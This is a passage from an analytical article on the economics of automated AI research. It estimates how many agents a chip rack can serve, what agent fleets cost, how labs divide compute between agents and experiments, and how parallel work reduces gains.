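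SemiAnalysis built the other benchmark, AgentX, as part of InferenceX. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as a test of long coding sessions, alongside older tests with fixed input and output lengths. AgentX replays traces of real sessions the same way on every system. The people who recorded the sessions agreed to share them, and the traces keep each session's structure but not its private content. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, AgentX measures how many sessions a system can serve, how long each agent waits and how fast it then writes. It also tracks whether repeated text is still in the chips' own memory, has moved to the server's memory or has to be read again. Epoch's formulas of May 2026 leave out where repeated text is kept, which accounts for most of the difference between 300 and 2,900 agents per rack.

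### Why H100-equivalents are a poor guide to fleet size

If memory limits the number of agents, adding up the chips' arithmetic speeds gives the wrong estimate of how many agents they can run. In November 2026 Epoch introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones, and it accounts for memory size, bandwidth, communication between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, one GB300 can do the agent work of eight H200s, although its lead in eight-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

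By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's AI computing power in eight-bit arithmetic and 73% of its capacity for running agents. Per unit of arithmetic, they provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips did on average. Two actors with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore run very different numbers of agents if one has Blackwell racks and the other has older chips.

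The difference is largest for small owners. A university with one server of eight H200s has about the agent capacity of a single GB300, which is one seventy-second of a rack. If a rack runs 800 to 2,900 agents with long histories, the server runs about 11 to 40. If research needs at least ten agents, that is still a useful number, but only just at the lower end. Small owners also benefit less from batching, because a server has to move all the weights for every step, however few agents it serves. Assuming that the number of agents is proportional to the number of chips therefore works well for an actor with many racks but overstates how many agents a single server can run.

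The world's capacity for running agents is also growing faster than its computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all AI chips sold up to each quarter. An actor that bought no chips during that year could still run as many agents as before, but its share of the world's capacity fell to just over a fifth of what it had been.

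Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of total capacity. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. Epoch AI estimates that the next generation, Vera Rubin, will run only about 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300. In May, Epoch had expected inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and to be limited by arithmetic in the long run. It estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year, close to the growth in agent capacity.

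The index is a calculation that doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch tested it on Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The estimate of agents per rack above could also easily be off by a factor of two.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the whole world could run based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye take the HBM that suppliers should ship from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many GB300s it would be enough for, and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run. They count an agent as one session that runs without a break.

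*Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, estimates that the chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents on today's most capable models. Because the agents would work nights and weekends, their hours would equal those of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model.

That is 11 times the upper figure for the most capable models and almost 60 times the lower one. Since the chips are the same, the difference comes entirely from how many agents each chip can run. The models themselves probably explain part of it. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. It guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold its tokens close to cost. If those guesses are right,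 GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, most likely because it is much larger. A larger KV cache would further reduce the number of agents per chip at the long inputs that agents need.

A factor of four explains only part of a gap of 11 to 60, and the method probably explains some of the rest. Li and Bye could use serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro because anyone can run it on their own chips and count the agents, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Epoch lists the cost of an agent-hour among the report's inputs. An estimate for closed models based on costs would also include profit margins, idle chips and other overheads that a benchmark on well-tuned hardware leaves out, so the two figures would differ by more than the models do.

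The Kimi calculation supports the higher figure for efficient open models. At 800 to 2,900 agents per rack, the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 could run between 38 and 140 million agents. Two more years of growth at 3.4-fold a year would bring this to between 440 million and 1.6 billion. The top of that range is not far below 1.9 billion, even though the calculation starts from Nvidia's racks alone, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

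Neither figure forecasts how many agents will do AI research. Chips shipped by the end of 2027 may sit unused until data centers are ready for them, and many will train models or serve ordinary customers. The totals also depend on which open-weight model proves capable of AI research. If it is as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single rack will run a few thousand copies. If it needs as much hardware per agent as today's leading closed models seem to, the same rack may run a few hundred or fewer, and a single server might run only one or two, assuming the model fits in its memory.

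## What a fleet of research agents costs

A thousand agents can do the work of about thirty researchers or about a thousand, depending on how many tokens the model needs to do what a person does in an hour. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent work that replaces one skilled human researcher on the tasks the agent can do. The number of researcher-equivalents in a fleet is the number of tokens it writes in a day divided by the number needed to replace one person's working day.

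### Converting tokens into researchers

In October 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day if the chips reached 5% to 30% of their peak speed. GPT-5 probably took 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on use. ChatGPT sent around four billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who call the model from their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch's median estimate from both methods was 19 trillion.

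Epoch then converted tokens into workers, again in two ways. The first assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which made OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought. The second used METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

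The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. OpenAI's daily token count accounts for a factor of ten. The number of tokens equivalent to a human working day ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, another factor of 33. More data on OpenAI's servers would therefore narrow the interval only a little, since most of the uncertainty is about how many tokens match a day of human work, which depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take.

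The 7 million also applies only to tasks the model can do. If GPT-5 fails at a task however long it reasons, a researcher still has to do it. Research projects include both kinds of task, so the tasks left to people limit how much agents can speed up a project. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast.

Tasks near the limit of a model's ability are also much more expensive. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 can do an hour of human work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But Ord's reading of METR's chart put GPT-5 at $120 per hour of human work on two-hour tasks. At $10 per million output tokens, $120 buys 12 million tokens, or 96 million for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then replace about 200,000 workers, half of Epoch's lower bound. This estimate is rough,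 because part of the $120 went to input tokens and Ord suspected that the price was too high. Still, much research is probably closer to these difficult tasks than to the average software task.

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this possibility further. Suppose the first AI systems to match top experts cost ten times as much as the experts do. A leading company has $15 million worth of compute per hour, an expert costs $300 an hour, and an AI system works four times as many hours as a person:

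($15 million / $300) / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

An actor with a thousandth of that compute would have 20 human equivalents. According to the post, this phase will probably be short, perhaps three months or less, because the number of human equivalents might grow more than 20-fold a year as efficiency improves. If it grew 50-fold, the company would have a million within a year.

### The AI 2027 forecast

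AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many copies of these systems the leading company could then run. The summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of the company's compute. The detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each. The summary's fleet would produce 2.6 times as many tokens in total as the table's. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to about 2.7 million tokens, which is Epoch's median, the table's fleet equals about 8 million researchers and the summary's about 21 million.

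Dean also calculates how many copies an operator gives up for speed, using 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s. With their memory full, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the operator instead spreads each running model over ten chips and limits it to ten requests at a time, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only 7% as many tokens in total.

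Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 has held up well so far. The 48,000 Nvidia racks sold by then hold about 8.6 million H100e, at Dean's rate of 2.5 per Blackwell chip. If those racks made up 40% of the world's compute, as Epoch's figures suggest, the total was about 22 million.

Dean's assumptions about model size look far too pessimistic for today's open-weight models. Dean assumes a model in early 2027 that uses 10 trillion parameters per token, about 100 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each copy of that model needs 25 gigabytes for a KV cache of 20,000 tokens, whereas Kimi K2.6 needs 0.7 gigabytes for the same text. But 20,000 tokens is a short context for an agent today.

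Dean also expected a "superhuman coder" in the first quarter of 2027, with 300,000 copies running and AI progress at four times its normal speed. As of late 2026, the published evidence from the leading companies points to less than that.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Programmer Simon Willison estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day by mid-August. These figures count everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

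The research organization also used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays, or about 25 agent-hours, for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. These figures give a rough minimum price for an hour of an agent's work. If the top tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day, which is at least $38 per agent-hour. OpenAI's own cost is lower, since customers' prices normally include a profit.

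At Epoch's $1 to $10 per hour of human work, $600 would buy each researcher the output of another 8 to 75 people. Nothing else OpenAI reports suggests a gain of this size. Its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than these measures. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the tokens its agents write. In the six months before the report, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

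Anthropic gives the size of its fleet in agents rather than dollars. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That is a tenth of the number Dean forecast for the leading company in early 2027. Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from this platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

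Anthropic's 30,000 agents seem to have been worth far fewer than 30,000 researchers, which would be three times the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch estimates all the frontier companies together employed in 2025. METR put Anthropic's gain at about a doubling in pace over a year, according to AP (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the evidence for this estimate is hard to check from outside.

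A separate estimate is based on Anthropic's code contributors, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If output doubled, the whole fleet would add about as much as Anthropic's existing research staff produces, so each agent would add only a fraction of a researcher's output.

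### The price of four fleets

The following table gives calculated costs, not provider quotes, for fleets that run Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks, with every agent writing 35 tokens per second around the clock. Agents with short contexts keep 27,000 tokens in the cache, so a rack can run about 3,800 of them. Those with long contexts keep 128,000, so a rack can run about 800. Power is 1,700 watts per chip, Dean's figure for a data center at its peak. The rent is assumed to be $5 per chip-hour, and the yearly costs are proportional to it.

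| Agents | Context | Chips | Racks | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | short | 11 | 0.15 | 19 kW | $0.5 million |
| 100 | long | 17 | 0.24 | 29 kW | $0.7 million |
| 1,000 | short | 26 | 0.36 | 44 kW | $1.1 million |
| 1,000 | long | 90 | 1.3 | 150 kW | $3.9 million |
| 10,000 | short | 190 | 2.6 | 320 kW | $8.3 million |
| 10,000 | long | 900 | 12.5 | 1.5 MW | $39 million |
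| 100,000 | short | 1,900 | 26 | 3.2 MW | $83 million |
| 100,000 | long | 9,000 | 125 | 15 MW | $390 million |

Small fleets need more chips per agent because they gain less from batching. A hundred agents with short contexts need eleven chips on their own, but would need only two if they could take a proportional share of a full rack.

Owning the chips would be cheaper than renting them. Dean puts the cost of owning a B200, a comparable Blackwell chip, at $50,000, or $1.43 an hour over four years. Renting may also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

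Buying tokens from a host is a third option, and its price depends on how the host charges for text the model has already read. The 126,000 tokens an agent writes in an hour cost 38 cents at Amazon's price for Ergo. If the agent writes 500 tokens per turn and the host charges the full input price for its 27,000-token history every turn, rereading that history adds 6.8 million input tokens an hour, which cost $6.80. The same hour costs 10 to 15 cents on rented chips that keep the history in memory.

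Epoch's median conversion equates an agent that writes 35 tokens per second all day with 1.1 researchers, so a thousand long-context agents would replace about 1,100 people for $3.9 million a year. If matching one researcher's working day takes 96 million tokens, the rate implied by GPT-5's cost near its limit, the same agents would replace about 30 people. Each researcher-equivalent would then cost about $125,000 a year, still less than many AI researchers earn.

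### Whether a thousand agents are really this cheap

On these figures, a mid-sized technology company could afford to run thousands of copies. Five thousand agents with long contexts need about six racks and $20 million a year. But the table assumes an efficient model that gets things right without help. The $38 an hour from OpenAI's figures is 85 times the table's 45 cents, and at that rate a thousand agents working around the clock would cost about $330 million a year. OpenAI's profit margin explains part of the difference. Its models are also probably much larger, and its agents may write faster than 35 tokens per second.

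Failed attempts increase the compute a fleet needs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the operator can recognize a success, each success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At a success rate of 25%, the operator needs four times the compute for the same results, so work that would take a thousand reliable agents takes 4,000, or five racks instead of 1.3. In research, recognizing a success often requires somebody to read and judge the result.

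Supervising the agents may cost more than the chips. Suppose each of a thousand agents finishes one four-to-eight-hour task a day, half the tasks need one intervention, and each intervention takes 15 minutes. The fleet then needs 125 hours of skilled attention a day, or about 16 people. At $300 an hour, they cost $37,500 a day, compared with $10,800 for the chips. A university group with three researchers could rent a thousand agents but couldn't supervise them unless the agents were more reliable than those at OpenAI in 2026.

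A larger model would also cost more to run. A rack would still run about 600 long-context agents with Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 800 for K2.6, if the cache per token were the same size. Li and Bye estimate that the leading closed models may need 11 to 58 times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an open-weight model capable of automated research needed more hardware than K2.6 by the same factor, a thousand agents would need 14 to 72 racks and cost $44 million to $230 million a year.

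With four attempts per task as well, the bill rises to between $175 million and $900 million. A large company or a wealthy state could still pay this, but a university or a start-up couldn't. A thousand agents are therefore fairly easy to afford with an efficient open-weight model, but hard to afford if the first model able to do automated research is as compute-intensive and unreliable as this case assumes. The expensive case seems more likely at first, because developers usually reach a new level of ability with large models and long reasoning before they reduce the cost.

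None of these sums includes the cost of experiments. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments, nearly six times what it uses to run the agents that design them.

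## The compute that experiments need

A researcher can test an idea about training only by training a model. Suppose an agent proposes a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights as it learns. Writing the code may take an hour. Then the agent has to train one model with the old rule and one with the new, usually at several sizes, because an improvement in a small model can vanish in a large one. An actor that uses all its chips to run agents will get a long list of ideas but can't find out which work.

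### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and just under $2 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, basic research, synthetic data (training text written by models) and unreleased models. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

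Final training runs also take a minority of research compute at two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' stock-market filings in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. Only MiniMax's share fits this idea, and all three estimates have wide margins of error.

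These shares measure spending, and chips do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments than in final runs because they sit idle between tests, after failed jobs and during debugging. Agents that monitor the runs around the clock could recover some of that idle time.

By 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use of Claude, and at most 27% to serving customers. Internal use presumably includes Anthropic's research agents, but the company doesn't report them separately. Chan and colleagues want governments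 to consider requiring such data, because nobody can estimate well how much extra agents would speed up progress without knowing how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

### When labor grows and compute doesn't

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is

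F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *F* is the effective research effort, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labor, whether people or agents do it. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labor can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Take equal weights (γ = 0.5), start with *K*, *L* and *F* all at 1, and increase only the labor:

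| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× labor | 100× labor | 1,000× labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps effort. The cap can still be fairly high, as the row for 0.8 shows, and it also depends on the weight on compute. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, more labor alone could raise effort fivefold instead of twofold. The argument that compute will hold back automated research therefore depends on an elasticity well below 1 or a large weight on compute.

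Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into an equation for the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a scaling constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ*, which is at most 1, reduces the return when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, so *L* grows with *A*. If *σ* is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If *σ* is below 1, *F* reaches its ceiling, and progress accelerates only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high *φ* implausible, because human researchers could then produce the same acceleration without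 any agents.

### An estimate from four companies

Until 2025 the debate relied on an elasticity of substitution estimated for manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument for a compute bottleneck, in which Epoch cites Oberfield and Raval for the estimate and admits that no good one existed for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu tried to get one from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case

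ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by σ percent. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, give σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 once it includes the uncertainty in the underlying data. By this estimate labor replaces compute easily.

The same data lead to the opposite conclusion if *K* counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, which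 would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of *K* fell in one and rose in the other. Over the decade, wages took a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. Raw compute got cheaper over the same period and the companies bought more of it, as they would if it could replace staff. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If *K* is measured in such experiments, the companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

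Research compute matters most here, and the data on it are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later breakdown suggests that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs. Both elasticities would be the same with any other constant ratio, but not if the ratio drifted over the decade.

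The regression gives some evidence for the frontier-experiments version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but it changed completely. However, adding a variable to a badly specified regression can also make it worse. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They take Whitfill and Wu's result to mean that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. If they do, more efficient algorithms wouldn't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the full-size run by the same factor.

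### What better researchers get from the same chips

Researchers at the companies mostly expect compute to be the main constraint, but they disagree widely about how tight it is. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that 30 copies of every colleague had appeared, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies labor by 900. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips. The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go with particular improvements:

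| Researcher | Progress with 900× labor | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4–5 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 1.5–2× | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3–4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1–2 | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

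Overall the answers imply progress 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal weights and no loss from working in parallel, 900 times the labor would double research effort at σ = 0.5 and raise it 30-fold at σ = 1. The answers therefore fit an elasticity between those values, or σ = 1 with a sizable loss from parallel work. They can't settle the matter, because they come from five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, and Forethought notes that these people probably expect faster progress than most of the field does. The scenario also favors the agents by assuming that their chips are free.

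The gains come from making each experiment use less compute or provide more information. One interviewee considered an experiment a bug if it turned out to address a misguided question, and thought that avoiding such experiments would save a great deal of compute. Stopping hopeless runs early also saves compute. If agents could recognize 80% of runs as failures after a fifth of their planned length, the average run would use 36% of its budget, and agents could test almost three times as many ideas on the same chips. Choosing better ideas may matter even more, because a few experiments probably account for most of the value. Another interviewee doubted this, saying competent researchers already choose close to optimally.

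The usefulness of smaller tests is the most disputed point. Coding time, rather than compute, usually limits small experiments, so agents would speed them up most. But some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, researchers testing only on GPT-2 could not have discovered that the method works in larger models, however many tests they ran.

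*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, makes the case for large gains from automation by first imagining a company with less labor than normal. SlowCorp has 800 average researchers, one week and 500 million H100s. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers of mixed ability, a year and 10 million H100s. Both can use about 10 million chip-years, but SlowCorp would surely get much less done. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best, 50 years and the same 10 million chip-years. The post argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help about as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and its best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

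The comparison works only if today's companies aren't already near the point where more labor stops helping. A critic in the post's comments replies that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which haven't multiplied as raw compute has. The other side suggests that AutomatedCorp could make its training run a thousand times smaller, which equals giving up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, and then run many experiments close to that size. This seems a good answer for a company that can make up four years quickly, but a poor one for an actor whose rivals keep training at full size.

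Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the opposite side. It cites a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the program about five times as fast. At σ = 1, this would imply weights of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labor, so a hundredfold increase in labor would speed up research only fourfold. The article also argues that a company should run agents only if their ideas are better than those of its best people, because every agent takes chips away from experiments. That goes too far, because agents also do coding, monitoring and analysis, and an agent on an efficient model takes up less than a tenth of a recent chip.

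### Research that needs little compute

How scarce experiment compute is depends on the kind of research. Sorted from the least compute to the most:

| Research | What a test involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and analysis of published results | No training | Anyone who can run agents |
| Prompts, tools and ways to organize agents | Running an existing model on sample tasks | Anyone who can run agents |
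| Faster code for training and inference | Timing it on a few chips | An owner of one server |
| Fine-tuning for particular skills | Short training runs on an existing model | A server to a few racks, depending on the model |
| Architecture, optimizers and data mixtures | Training small models from scratch, then larger ones | Small tests on a rack, large ones on thousands of chips |
| New methods for the largest models | Training runs near full size | A few companies |

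Several items near the top have already produced gains. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute, so plentiful agents would produce many more specialized models.

Open weights reduce the compute that some experiments need, which moves them up this table. Testing a fine-tuning method on a very large model used to require training that model first. Moonshot has already trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, so researchers can skip that step. If full fine-tuning takes four times the memory of the weights at two bytes each, as it does for Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would need about 22 terabytes, or about 120 GPUs of the kind used in GB200 racks. Open weights help much less with pre-training research, because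 testing each new idea requires training a model from scratch.

### Dividing a thousand chips

An actor might have 1,000 GB200 chips, about fourteen racks, and run agents on Kimi K2.6 with long contexts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At 30% of its peak speed, one chip would therefore take about two days to run a small test that trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. A medium test with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take 200 chip-days.

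Suppose each test also takes one researcher-day of design, coding and analysis. The table below uses both earlier estimates of how many people a thousand agents replace, 1,100 and 30. The actor does best when its agents prepare exactly as many tests as the remaining chips can run:

| Test | 1,000 agents replace | Agents to run | Chips for agents | Chips for tests | Tests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
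| Small | 1,100 people | 430 | 44 | 956 | 480 |
| Small | 30 people | 6,500 | 590 | 410 | 205 |
| Medium | 1,100 people | 5 | 9 | 991 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 people | 160 | 22 | 978 | 4.9 |

Labor takes more than half of the chips only if the tests are small and the agents inefficient. In the other cases, experiments take over 95%. If a medium test needed ten researcher-days instead of one, even inefficient agents would take only about an eighth of the chips. Bigger tests quickly become impractical. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would occupy all 1,000 chips for 20 days. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months, and a run of that size would occupy the 1,000 chips for four to eighteen years.

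The table assumes that σ is zero, meaning that extra agents can't improve the tests. For medium tests, the actor could probably do better with more agents than the table allows. Another thousand agents would take 90 chips and cut the number of tests by about 9%, so they would be worth running if they raised the average value of a test by more than 10%. By the interviewees' estimates, better design and fewer bugs could achieve that. A sensible split for this actor is probably 50 to 200 chips for agents and the rest for experiments.

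Because the production function has constant returns to scale, an actor with a hundredth of a leader's chips that divides them in the same proportions has a hundredth of the leader's research effort, whatever the elasticity. A high elasticity lets both actors get more from extra agents but doesn't narrow the gap between them. The smaller actor can still narrow it by copying the leader's published results or by working on smaller models.

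## What more copies add

Research rarely speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Going from one thousand agents to ten thousand will usually increase progress by much less than a factor of ten, so an actor with a hundredth of a leader's research effort may still progress more than a hundredth as fast.

### Why extra agents achieve less

Agents repeat one another's work when they don't know what the others are doing. If each agent picks one of 10,000 equally promising ideas at random, a thousand agents would test about 950 different ideas, and ten thousand would test about 6,300, or 6.6 times as many. Copies of one model probably do worse, because they had the same training and tend to favor the same ideas. If they all choose from the same 1,000 favorites, a thousand agents would test about 630 ideas and ten thousand would test all 1,000, only 1.6 times as many.

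*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of agents, called laboratories, wrote research papers and shared them. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, and its best method reached 78.2% accuracy on a math benchmark. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers for about $280 and reached 79.8%. They reached a given score sooner than the single laboratory, but sometimes ran similar experiments before they could see one another's results. Tripling the work added only 1.6 percentage points, which may be due both to this duplication and to the difficulty of improving a high score.

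Human scientists who use AI also seem to converge on similar topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that they publish three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study collectively shrinks by 4.63%. The effect is small and arises because AI-assisted work moves to areas with plenty of data. A fleet of identical agents could narrow the range much further.

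Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to AI agents. If *N* agents can divide a share *p* of a project among themselves and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

With *p* at 90%, a thousand agents finish 9.91 times as fast as one, and ten thousand finish 9.99 times as fast. The extra 9,000 agents cut the time by less than 1% and would be more useful on another project.

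Finally, someone has to combine the results. A thousand agents form about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand form about 50 million, so if every pair had to exchange results, ten times the agents would need about a hundred times the communication. Having agents report to a few coordinators avoids most of that communication, but gives the coordinators more to read. Two improvements that work separately may also fail together, which only another experiment can show. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some goals leave little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips reaches 50% of the possible efficiency, no number of agents can make it more than twice as fast.

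### Research effort to the power of lambda

Economists combine these losses into one number, the exponent λ in the equation for algorithmic progress. If experiment compute grows along with the fleet, the pace of progress at a given level of technology is proportional to

*N*^λ

where *N* is the number of researchers or agents. At λ = 1 there is no parallelization penalty, and twice the agents make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it 1.4 times as fast. The table gives the pace relative to a single agent:

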